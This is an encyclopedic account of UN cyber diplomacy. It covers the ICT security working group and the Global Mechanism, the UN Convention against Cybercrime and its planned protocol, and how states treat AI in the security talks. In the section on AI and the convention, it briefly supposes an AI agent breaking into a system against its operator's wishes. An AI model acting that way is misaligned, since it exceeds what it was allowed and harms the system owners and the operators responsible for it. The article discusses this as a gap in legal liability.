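# The UN working group on ICT security and the parallel UN tracks on cybercrime and AI

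## The working group on ICT security and its permanent successor, 1998 to 2026

The United Nations Open-ended Working Group on the security of information and communications technologies, which ran from 2021 to 2025, was a body where all UN member states could negotiate how governments should behave towards one another in cyberspace. "Information and communications technologies", or ICTs, is the UN's term for computers, networks and the data on them, and "ICT security" here roughly means cybersecurity between states. The working group held eleven week-long sessions and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over its work in 2026.

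Other UN bodies worked on related subjects in the same years. One negotiated a convention on cybercrime, the General Assembly passed resolutions on military use of AI, and governments set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on civilian AI. These tracks follow different rules and produce different kinds of results. Much of the separation between them comes from how the General Assembly divides its work.

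### How the General Assembly divides its work

The Assembly sends most of its agenda to six main committees, and all member states sit on each of them. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, the Second with economic matters, and the Third with social and human rights matters, including crime. Each committee debates and adopts draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly for a final decision. More than one committee can therefore take up the same technology in the same autumn. In November 2025 the Second Committee adopted a resolution on ICTs for sustainable development by 174 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). In the First Committee that autumn, Singapore tabled a draft on the outcome of the ICT security talks.

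Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. They carry political weight, but a state takes on new legal duties only in other ways, mainly by joining treaties.

The choice of committee affects which officials states send and limits what they can agree on, but it doesn't affect which states may attend, since all states belong to all committees. Security talks mostly draw arms control and cyber diplomats, while crime talks also draw prosecutors and officials from justice ministries. The working group came under the First Committee, and its final report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), treats crime as relevant where it could affect international peace and security, so rules for gathering evidence in ordinary fraud cases would not have fit naturally in it.

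The First Committee can adopt a contested text by majority. In its 2025 session it adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations account. The Assembly, however, told the working group to act by consensus, which means adopting texts without a vote or formal objection, so any single state could block one.

### Six expert groups and two rival processes

Russia first brought ICT security to the First Committee, and in 1998 the General Assembly adopted resolution 53/70, its first on ICTs and international security. From 2004 the Assembly set up six Groups of Governmental Experts in succession. Paul Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that governments nominate some 15 to 20 experts, who study a problem behind closed doors for a couple of years and issue a report if they all agree. Four of the six groups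 issued reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2015 report contained the 11 norms that are still the core of the UN's work on ICT security.

The group that ended in 2017 broke down over international law. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to cyber operations. Cuba publicly objected that this wording would legitimise military responses to cyber incidents. There was almost the same argument eight years later.

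In 2018 the Assembly responded to the breakdown by creating two bodies. Russia sponsored resolution 73/27, which set up the first open-ended working group, and the United States sponsored resolution 73/266, which set up a sixth expert group. Their mandates overlapped heavily and diplomats had to follow both, but both groups reached consensus in 2021. The working group mattered most for states that had never sat on an expert group, because it let them take part directly in affirming the norms. It kept agreement possible by moving disputed ideas, including new legally binding obligations, into a chair's summary that did not need everyone's approval.

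In 2020, before that group had finished, the Assembly passed resolution 75/240, which created the second working group, again on a proposal by Russia and like-minded states.

### The five pillars and the norms

The expert groups and working groups together produced what the UN calls the framework of responsible state behaviour. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a volume from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), set out its five pillars:

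- a shared understanding of existing and potential threats;
- the 11 norms;
- the affirmation that international law applies to the use of ICTs;
- confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of contacts, which lower the risk that one government misreads another;
- capacity-building, meaning help with skills, laws and institutions.

The norms are voluntary and non-binding. Under norm (c), states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs. For example, a government that learns that such an attack on a foreign power grid is running from servers in its country should act to stop it. Under norm (f), states should not themselves carry out or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Each state decides which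 of its infrastructure is critical. Under norm (h), states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty.

The qualifying words limit these norms considerably. "Knowingly" leaves a government room to plead ignorance. Norm (f) covers only conduct that international law already forbids, so its reach depends on what that law forbids in cyberspace, which states dispute. Compliance is also a problem. Meyer finds the norms frequently "honoured in the breach" and points to the malware that states have placed in their adversaries' power grids and water systems.

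### What the working group did, 2021 to 2025

Resolution 75/240 asked the working group, as a priority, to develop the norms further and find ways to implement them, and "if necessary" to change or add to them. That wording suited both those who wanted to implement the existing norms and those who wanted new rules. The mandate also covered threats, international law, confidence-building, capacity-building and the design of a regular UN dialogue on the subject.

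Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired all eleven sessions. His main technique was the annual progress report, a consensus text that recorded what states had agreed so far and gave the next year's talks a starting point. The first report covered sessions one to three, the second sessions four and five, and the third sessions six to eight. The last three sessions took place on 2–6 December 2024, 17–21 February 2025 and 7–11 July 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers over the whole process.

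The working group's most concrete product is the Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened on 9 May 2024. Participating states name diplomatic and technical contacts whom other governments can reach when an incident occurs. The UN Secretariat tests the list with a "ping" every six months, and in March 2025 Gafoor ran four days of simulation exercises with UN bodies and interested states. Nomination is voluntary, and the final report urged the remaining states to name their contacts. Russia, which proposed the directory, cites it as proof that consensus can produce practical results.

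States also agreed in the third progress report on eight modest, voluntary confidence-building measures, such as using the directory and sharing national strategies. The first global roundtable on capacity-building met on 10 May 2024. The talks also encouraged states to publish their own interpretations of how international law applies to conduct in cyberspace. More than 35 states and the African Union have done so, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

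The final report brought this work together. Its section on threats covers ransomware, undersea cables and the market for commercial intrusion tools, and includes a paragraph on AI and quantum computing. The most important part of the report is an annex that completes the design of the Global Mechanism.

### What stayed unsettled

The third progress report included a draft checklist of practical actions for putting each norm into effect. Meyer lists the checklist among the working group's achievements, but states never finished it. In the final report, they passed it to the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization". The Stimson Center suspects a trade in which one side gave up the checklist and the other gave up stronger language on new norms.

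Proposals for new binding obligations had a similar outcome. Russia wants a universal convention on international information security and submitted a concept for one in 2023. It cites the UN cybercrime convention, which a separate Ad Hoc Committee negotiated, as evidence that existing law falls short. Israel argued in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) that states must first agree on how existing law applies and need no new treaty at present. The final report makes no commitment on this issue, noting only "the possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate".

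States agree on existing law in general terms. They reaffirmed that the UN Charter applies, that states must not threaten or use force, and that they must not intervene in each other's internal affairs, including by means of ICTs. They have not agreed on how particular rules work in practice, such as when an intrusion that does no damage violates sovereignty, or how much a state must do to stop attacks from its territory.

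States disagree most sharply over humanitarian law. Cuba and Nicaragua reject attempts to force its application to cyberspace, and Cuba argues that applying it amounts to tacit consent to armed conflict there. Cuba maintains this objection even though the 2021 expert group stated that recalling the principles of humanitarian law by no means legitimises or encourages conflict. Switzerland and many other states want detailed work on how the law protects civilians.

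A proposal to give international law its own group within the Global Mechanism failed in the last week. According to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), some of the opposition came from European states and the United States. Although they support applying existing law, they worried that the group would be used to promote a treaty. Other delegations, particularly African ones, replied that creating a space for discussion would not determine the outcome. Egypt called the group's omission "very alarming".

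### Was the consensus worth its price?

Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, wrote that the final text could be seen as "simply the lowest common denominator". The Stimson Center traced how the text shrank over three revisions, as recommendations and decisions became topics for later debate. The adopted report reaffirms more than once that international law applies, although both organisations wrote that the chair had removed earlier consensus language reaffirming this. Australia regretted more specific losses: the deletion of a reference to a Red Cross and Red Crescent resolution on ICTs in armed conflict, and the absence of human rights law from the paragraph summarising the legal debate.

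States on the other side were disappointed too. Eleven of them, including Russia, China and Iran, complained of an imbalance between implementing old norms and developing new ones. The United States joined the consensus but dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments commonly use such statements to record their objections without blocking a consensus text.

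The defence of the outcome is that competing processes might have emerged without it. Egypt, despite its complaints, said that its main priority was a single process with no "vacuum or competitive initiatives". Its fear was realistic, because France had proposed a permanent Programme of Action in 2020, with EU backing, while Russia championed the working group. If the July session had failed, each camp could have taken its own resolution to the First Committee, as Russia and the United States did in 2018. A second split would have hurt small delegations most, since they lack the staff to cover parallel forums. The Stimson Center points out that the mechanism's full title joins a French and a Russian proposal end to end.

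The bargain looks defensible because states kept the norms and the general statement on law, and gained a forum that no camp boycotts. But they also kept the veto and left the disputes they had postponed to the new body.

### How the Global Mechanism works

The Assembly endorsed the final report, and with it the mechanism, in resolution 80/16, which Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* dates to 5 December 2025. The mechanism runs in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold a one-week plenary and a one-week meeting of thematic groups. A review conference in the fifth year can change how the mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues. Meyer gives 2031 as the provisional date of the first review conference, though a five-year cycle that began in 2026 would end in 2030.

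The plenary follows the five pillars and takes all decisions by consensus. The thematic groups hold more practical talks. The first addresses specific challenges in ICT security, and the second addresses how to speed up capacity-building. A typical meeting starts with briefings by experts from a pool that states nominate, moves to discussion of a few chosen issues, and may end in draft recommendations. The groups meet in hybrid form, so under UN practice they are informal and cannot take decisions. Their facilitators pass recommendations to the plenary, where any state can block them.

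Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations may attend the plenary as consultative participants. Organisations that already hold consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council need only tell the Secretariat of their interest. All others apply during a yearly window and, if no state objects, receive accreditation for the rest of the five-year cycle. An objecting state must inform the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then consults informally for up to three months and reports to the next plenary. She can propose admitting the organisation only if there is consensus, which the objecting state can withhold.

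In a paper that 42 states co-sponsored, Canada and Chile had proposed a stricter procedure that would have required written, public reasons for each objection and a majority vote where consensus failed. The proposal did not survive the negotiations. Russia defends the veto as a sovereign right and accuses some organisations of spreading political propaganda. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of 92 applicants in the first accreditation window, many of which operate or study the networks under discussion. Excluding them deprives the body of much of the expertise it needs for practical work, which is its stated purpose.

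### The first year

States held the organisational session on 30–31 March 2026 and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, unopposed as the first chair for a two-year term. Digital Watch recorded that Russia objected to the "silence procedure" used before the election, under which a nomination stands unless someone speaks up by a deadline. Russia argued that this had left other states no chance to put forward candidates.

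The session then stalled over procedure. López wanted to appoint two co-facilitators for each thematic group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The EU, Egypt, Senegal and many others agreed. Russia, supported by Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba, held that member states had to approve the appointments by consensus. Iran added that an early draft had included a clause giving the chair this power, but negotiators had deliberately removed it, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. States also failed to agree on the agenda for July because they disagreed over the wording of one item.

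By the first plenary, on 20–24 July 2026, López had found a way to proceed despite both disputes. States adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection. She confirmed Australia and Egypt as co-facilitators of the first group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as co-facilitators of the second. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* notes that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that still wanted a formal election or explicit consensus. The positions on excluded organisations did not change.

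Delegations mostly repeated familiar positions during the week. They made 324 statements, half of them by women. Russia again pressed for binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association that took part in the preparatory talks. The EU wanted practical work on ransomware, critical infrastructure and the security effects of AI. India pledged money for an online portal on capacity-building, which the UN Secretariat could not easily have paid for given its current finances. In March, many developing countries had urged the mechanism to put a UN voluntary fund for capacity-building into operation. In its final report, the working group had agreed only to keep discussing the fund.

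López closed the session by appealing for flexibility. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), she said that consensus would remain the rule but could not become "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal". The thematic groups had no precedent, and she had less than five months to prepare them. Her office circulated a proposal for their topics at the end of August and guiding questions in mid-November.

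The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. The first group will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. The second will discuss the basic capacities that states need to protect that infrastructure and apply the framework. States still disagree about who may speak in the groups. Canada and others read the 2025 agreement as opening the groups to outside experts and the wider stakeholder community throughout. Iran holds that the plenary's accreditation rules, including the right to object, also apply to the groups. López is still consulting on how any recommendations will reach the 2027 plenary.

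## The cybercrime convention and its overlap with the working group, 2019 to 2026

While the working group discussed voluntary norms, a second UN body open to all member states was writing a binding treaty on cybercrime. The General Assembly had created this body, the Ad Hoc Committee, in 2019 through its Third Committee. It produced the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, the first global treaty on the subject. In early December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications, and it was not yet in force. Signing shows an intention to join a treaty, and ratifying is the later step by which a state agrees to be bound.

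### A rival to the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on law and human rights, had already opened its own Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. States outside Europe can join, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports 82 members, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria.

Russia helped to draft the Budapest Convention but never signed it. Its stated objection was that article 32, on access to data across borders, threatened sovereignty. Alexander Seger, former executive secretary of the Budapest Convention's committee, rejects that explanation in Just Security, arguing that Russia mainly wanted governments to control the information reaching their citizens. Seger has a stake in the older treaty, but Russia's drafts for the new one support his argument, since they included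 offences such as "extremism" and incitement to subversive activities.

Russia first pressed for a UN treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010. States instead set up an expert group, which met seven times without agreeing that a treaty was needed. In December 2019 Russia took the matter directly to the General Assembly. Its resolution, 74/247, had seventeen co-sponsors, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to The Cipher Brief. It passed with only a relative majority. According to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026), Western states opposed it because they thought countries needed training and practical help more urgently than years of talks on a parallel instrument.

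After losing the vote, the United States and its allies joined the talks to shape the text. The first session opened in New York in early 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The session meant to be the last, in January and February 2024, ended without agreement. The CyberPeace Institute names the range of crimes to be covered as a key dispute. The committee approved a draft that August. Unlike the working group, the committee could settle disputes by voting, and Iran, with Russian support, tried but failed to have the human rights safeguards voted out. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote, in resolution 79/243.

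Pavlova and colleagues attribute the sudden agreement more to fatigue than to real consensus. It also depended on a concession to Russia. The same resolution required the committee to then negotiate a supplementary protocol, which could add further offences. Russia got its global treaty, but most of the core provisions come from the convention it had refused to sign.

### Offences, evidence and safeguards

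The full text is in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). Articles 7 to 17 require each party to criminalize eleven kinds of conduct. Five concern attacks on computers and data: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, and the misuse of devices such as hacking tools and stolen passwords. The other six are forgery, theft or fraud by computer, child sexual abuse material, grooming, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds of any of these.

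The convention's rules on evidence extend well beyond cybercrime. Under article 35, parties help each other collect and share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which article 2 defines as an offence with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. Police can use the convention, for example, to request a murder suspect's messages from a server in another country. National law sets the penalties, so a government can bring more offences within the definition by raising their maximum sentences.

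Each party must also empower its authorities to order companies to preserve data for up to 90 days, renewable if national law allows, and to order people and service providers to hand data over. Authorities must also be able to search computers, collect traffic data in real time and, for serious offences specified in national law, intercept the content of communications. These powers apply to specific investigations, and the convention does not require states to store everyone's traffic.

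Article 6 requires parties to apply the convention consistently with their obligations under international human rights law. Article 24 subjects the investigative powers to proportionality and, "as appropriate", to safeguards such as judicial review and an effective remedy, but leaves the details to national law.

A state that receives a request for help has several grounds for refusing:

- the conduct is not a crime under its own law;
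- helping would be likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests;
- its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case;
- it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex, ethnic origin or a similar characteristic.

It must give reasons for a refusal. It can also withhold personal data that its data protection law does not allow it to transfer.

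### AI and the technology-neutral offences

The convention does not mention artificial intelligence, so it covers AI-aided crime only through offences that apply regardless of the technology used. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that using AI does not by itself turn an act into a new category of crime. For example, cloning a relative's voice to trick someone into sending money would be fraud under article 13, provided the deception is carried out through a computer system.

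The convention fits some other cases less well. Article 16 covers visual recordings that were private when made, so it probably doesn't cover a fabricated nude image of a real adult. A party may limit its offence on child abuse material to images of existing people, which would leave out wholly synthetic ones. Article 11 covers programs designed or adapted primarily for committing the computer offences, which includes a purpose-built hacking tool but not a general AI model that someone uses to write malware. The person using the model would still be liable for the attack. The computer offences also require intent, so prosecutors might have nobody to charge if an AI agent broke into a system against its operator's wishes.

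Sergei Plokhov of the Russian prosecutor general's office has proposed adding AI definitions to the convention, according to *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

### Crimes by persons and conduct by states

The working group's norms cover what governments do or knowingly allow, while the convention obliges governments to investigate and punish what people and companies do. Article 60 leaves states' other rights and duties under international law unchanged, so joining the convention does not alter what they owe each other under the UN Charter.

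Many incidents are both crimes and security matters. Stealing cryptocurrency is a crime under the convention, whose definition of property includes virtual assets. If a government is behind the theft and spends the money on weapons, the theft is also a security matter. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is normally the work of criminals, but it can shut down a hospital or a fuel pipeline.

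This overlap made it hard to decide how much crime the working group should cover. Discussing ransomware and cryptocurrency theft there risked repeating the Ad Hoc Committee's work, but leaving them out would have meant that a forum on international security did not cover some of the attacks that do most damage to essential services. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that over the five years delegations moved from listing types of malicious activity to discussing its consequences, including incidents that involve both states and non-state actors. That shift favoured including these crimes, and the final report covers ransomware.

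According to Pavlova and colleagues, negotiators removed a related paragraph from the final report at China's demand. It had suggested that states are responsible for proxies (groups that act on a government's behalf) operating from their territory. The two tracks overlapped most on this issue, because a gang that a government shelters or hires is both a criminal group and an instrument of the state.

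Russia cited the cybercrime talks as a precedent for the security talks. In March 2023 its delegation reminded the working group that a narrow group of states had once resisted a cybercrime treaty too, and predicted that talks on ICT security would follow the same course. The comparison is limited because governments had decades of prosecutions and national laws to build on for cybercrime, but they still disagree about how existing law applies to state operations. Holding both processes at once strained small countries, which often sent officials whose regular job was handling cross-border cybercrime cases.

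### A ransomware attack on a hospital

Suppose a gang in one country encrypts the records of a hospital in another and demands payment in cryptocurrency. The hospital's government traces the attack to servers in the gang's country.

Under norms (c) and (h), the host government should act once it knows of the attack and, if the hospital's country treats hospitals as critical infrastructure, respond to appropriate requests for help. Under norm (d), states should also consider how best to cooperate in prosecuting criminal uses of ICTs. The hospital's government could reach its counterpart through the working group's Points of Contact Directory, though neither the norms nor the directory creates a binding obligation.

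If both countries were parties to the convention and it were in force, the host would have legal duties. Breaking into the hospital's network and disabling it are crimes under articles 7, 9 and 10, and laundering the ransom is a crime under article 17. The case could then proceed as follows:

1. Police in the hospital's country contact the host's 24-hour contact point, which every party must maintain, and ask for the data on the servers to be preserved. The host must keep the data for at least 60 days.
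2. They send a formal request for the host to search the servers and disclose the data. The host must act quickly if the data could easily be lost.
3. They ask the host to trace and freeze the ransom.
4. They request the extradition of the suspects. If the host refuses solely because they are its own nationals, it must pass the case to its prosecutors without undue delay.

The convention's contact point serves police and prosecutors and is separate from the working group's directory. Responding to a serious attack on a hospital would probably require both.

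The host could still refuse help by citing its sovereignty or essential interests, but it would have to explain its refusal. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that a state which shelters criminals could be taken to the International Court of Justice, because the convention allows disputes to go there if negotiation fails and the parties cannot organise an arbitration. But states can opt out of that clause, and all three that have ratified so far have done so, according to the reservations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

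If the attackers work for the host government, norm (f), on damage to critical infrastructure, applies to that government directly. The hospital's country could publicly accuse the host and argue that the host is responsible under international law for the attack itself. The attackers would still be criminals under the convention, but the host would be investigating its own agents and would probably invoke national security. The convention has no procedure for holding a state responsible for an attack. At most, the hospital's country could complain under the convention that the host had failed to prosecute or cooperate.

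This part of the example is hypothetical because the convention is not yet in force. Until it is, the hospital's country can rely on the norms, general international law and any older treaties it shares with the host country, such as the Budapest Convention.

### The case against the treaty and the replies

Rights groups and technology companies raised concerns throughout the negotiations. *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes both, discusses the treaty in the context of governments' use of cybercrime laws to expand surveillance, restrict speech and pursue critics abroad.

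The text gives some grounds for this worry. A country that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison can treat it as a serious crime and ask other parties for the critic's emails. The safeguards depend heavily on national law, so they are weakest in countries with weak courts. Companies may have to help with interception and keep it secret, and authorities can order anyone who knows how a system works to provide the information they need to search it. Researchers who probe systems for security flaws also lack firm protection. Article 11 exempts tools for authorised testing, but under article 7 each state may choose whether illegal access requires dishonest intent.

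Supporters reply that the convention offers more protection than earlier UN crime treaties. Seger's article in Just Security calls its safeguards a precedent for future treaties but concedes that Russia may misuse the convention against dissidents and service providers. A state may refuse a request that it has good reason to regard as political persecution, or that concerns conduct legal under its own law. The convention also gives countries outside the Budapest system a legal channel. When the Assembly adopted it, the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024) stressed that cybercrime costs economies trillions each year and promised countries help in applying the treaty.

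These replies are convincing when the government receiving the request wants to protect the person concerned, but much less so when both governments are repressive, since neither has a reason to refuse. Such governments could cooperate without the convention, but it gives them a respectable legal basis and a standard procedure.

### Many signatures, few ratifications

Seventy-two states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Qatar ratified it on 4 February 2026, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Viet Nam on 17 April. Qatar declared that it is not bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and its national legislation and values.

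In May Pavlova and colleagues described slowing momentum and named Germany, Canada, India and Indonesia among the countries that were delaying. All four have since signed. Thirteen states signed between 22 and 25 September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December, including two-thirds of EU members, but no more states had ratified. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it needs 37 more. Russia itself has not yet ratified. Meduza reported in August that the Russian government planned to submit the treaty to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations.

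The United States has not signed the UN convention. American companies hold much of the evidence that investigators elsewhere need, and without US participation those investigators could not use the new treaty to obtain it. The Budapest Convention remains more useful for that purpose. States can sign the UN convention until 31 December 2026 and can join later by accession, a single step that replaces signing and ratifying.

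The Ad Hoc Committee has meanwhile failed to agree on how the treaty's governing body, the Conference of the States Parties, will work. It met in Vienna in January 2026 to draft the rules of procedure and deadlocked over outside participation. The EU, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted broad access for companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. Russia, Iran and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted to vet outsiders strictly, bar them from the technical working groups and limit what they could say about particular governments. The dispute resembles the one over accreditation in the Global Mechanism.

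Accounts differ on who was to blame. Pavlova and colleagues point mainly to Russia, but Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that the African Group was the most emphatic and formally rejected the chair's final compromise. His account makes it harder to attribute the split to Russian obstruction alone. The chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia of Brazil, said afterwards that cybercriminals were "very happy with the result". Money was also short, and Viet Nam had to help pay for the interpreters.

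### The planned protocol

The committee's next session is due in Vienna on 18–29 January 2027. The calendar in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* lists it as the first session to negotiate a protocol, although Tennant expected those talks to wait until the rules of procedure were finished.

Russia submitted a draft in June 2026. In РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), the foreign ministry's Grigory Lukyantsev says its proposed offences include terrorist and extremist activity, arms and drug trafficking, organising mass unrest, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and the use of AI for unlawful purposes. Anjum and Abdalla add that the draft has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that use ICTs and cause substantial harm, and that it proposes electronic surveillance and undercover operations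 online. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. China also wants to make advertising, payment and technical support firms potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

Critics fear that the protocol would bring back the controls on speech that negotiators kept out of the convention. "Extremism" has no agreed international meaning, and some governments apply the word to peaceful opponents. Lukyantsev presents the new offences as protection for young people, whom recruiters and traffickers reach online. Those harms are real, but addressing them does not require offences as open-ended as the ones Russia proposes.

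Other governments are more cautious. The United States calls the talks premature because nobody has tested the convention in practice, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support a protocol with a narrower scope. The EU wants evidence of a gap before states add any offence, and the United Kingdom would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties already cover the problem.

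The Conference cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has at least 60 parties, and it now has three. If the parties then fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the protocol, which would bind only the states that choose to join it. Western governments that sign the convention but do not ratify it would have no vote on adoption.

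## Artificial intelligence in the UN's security talks, 2022 to 2026

Artificial intelligence posed much the same problem for the working group as crime had. Attackers were starting to use it, but other UN bodies also had a claim to the subject, and states disagreed about how much of it belonged in talks on ICT security. They settled on a narrow approach, treating AI as a tool for attackers, a tool for defenders or a technology that itself needs protection. Since 2024 the General Assembly has dealt with military use of AI in separate resolutions.

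### From ChatGPT to "neutral" technology

The working group's first annual progress report, in 2022, referred only to "new and emerging technologies", which gave attackers more points of entry. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the next session, in March 2023, delegations were discussing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Dominioni and Persi Paoli record that El Salvador and France thought the models would help ordinary cybercriminals, Bangladesh and Mauritius feared more misinformation, and Germany raised both autonomous decision-making and bias in training data.

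China objected in March and again in July, when Russia and a group of like-minded states led by Nicaragua joined it. They argued that the working group was straying into the work of other UN processes.

The objection had some basis, since bias in training data, for example, has only a distant connection to international security. But the working group's mandate included studying "existing and potential threats", and malware written with AI clearly fits that description. In mid-2023 the group also had few other processes to intrude on. UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, and experts in Geneva were discussing autonomous weapons, but the Assembly did not adopt its first resolution on military AI until 17 months later.

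States on all sides often argued about mandates. In 2022 Australia, the EU and the Netherlands pointed to the Ad Hoc Committee when the working group discussed cybercrime. In 2024 Nicaragua's group, which again included China and Russia, criticised the attention to cryptocurrency.

Agreement became easier once delegations also discussed what AI could do for defenders. Malaysia, the United States, Israel and South Africa pointed to faster detection of attacks and faster responses. The third progress report, in 2024, included the idea that technologies are neutral in themselves, and states increasingly described AI this way in the last year of talks. Dominioni and Persi Paoli explain that this approach worked in negotiation because it let delegations acknowledge both risks and benefits without sounding alarmist.

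Calling AI neutral directs attention to users and away from developers, who decide which capabilities to build and whom to give access to. The term is accurate only in the sense that a model that finds flaws in software can serve an attacker or a defender.

### Paragraph 26 of the final report

The United Nations final report discusses AI mainly in paragraph 26, in the section on threats. The paragraph begins by saying that technology is neutral and that AI and quantum computing offer development opportunities. It adds that both could create vulnerabilities as well as security solutions. It also says that large language models and other generative models have "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. States also "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security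 of AI systems" and of the data used to train them.

The drafting is cautious. Many sentences in the section attribute concerns to states, but the one on malware and deepfakes begins "It was also noted", which leaves open who held that view. The sentence on safe AI systems has states as its subject but doesn't specify whether governments or companies should do the work.

No norm or recommendation specific to AI followed. The recommendation on threats is only that states keep discussing them, and possible cooperative measures, in the Global Mechanism.

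The existing norms still cover much of what paragraph 26 describes. If a government used AI to write malware and unlawfully damaged another country's power grid with it, norm (f) would apply as it would to malware written by hand. The closest norm for AI products is norm (i), under which states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools. In discussing that norm, the report encourages manufacturers to put product security ahead of speed to market. It doesn't say how this applies to a general-purpose model that can write both useful software and malware.

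### AI at the July 2026 plenary

A year later, AI was among the most common subjects in the Global Mechanism's debate on threats, which took up parts of two days. Many delegations described effects they were already seeing. The EU said new models were being used to exploit unpatched software flaws almost as soon as anyone discovered them, according to the UN transcript of 20 July. Italy said AI was finding flaws and producing attack code too fast for traditional responses. Switzerland said current models were overwhelming software providers, especially open-source maintainers, so that flaws might not be fixed in time.

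Smaller states had more specific fears. Vanuatu, which is highly exposed to cyclones and earthquakes, warned that a fabricated evacuation notice could send people towards danger. Algeria feared that if only a few actors held advanced AI tools for cyber operations, the digital divide would become a "security divide".

Türkiye made the most detailed proposal. It asked the mechanism to consider:

- shared assessments of AI-enabled threats;
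- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying "high-capacity" models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- structured sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents;
- closer alignment with international work on AI governance.

The second and third items would extend the talks beyond how states behave to how companies build and release models. Switzerland saw no need for new voluntary norms or confidence-building measures on AI, because the existing ones were not written for any particular technology. Estonia said the mechanism should examine how AI changes cyber threats, including attacks that poison the data AI systems rely on, but was not a forum for negotiating AI governance rules. According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand took a similar position the next day and asked that the mechanism concentrate on a shared understanding of what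 AI means for cybersecurity.

These replies are persuasive about attacks by states, because the norms apply whatever tools a state uses. They are less persuasive about access to dangerous capabilities, because the norms barely address a company's decision to release a model. Türkiye's proposal on incidents would also be hard to carry out. Even Kenya's earlier proposal for a voluntary UN repository of cyber threats, which would not name culprits, did not make it into a consensus report, partly because some states feared it would be politicised. Brazil still supports the repository.

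By July 2026, Russia and Western states had partly switched positions on the old objection about mandates. Russia had resisted discussing AI in 2023, but now it raised the subject. It complained that major technology developers, including AI companies, present themselves as neutral while working for the armed forces and intelligence agencies of their home countries. It wanted the plenary and the first thematic group to discuss this "militarization of the private sector". Western states were now among those warning against duplicating other UN work on AI. The United States did not mention AI in its statement on threats. It called for states to carry out the 11 norms and opposed new binding agreements.

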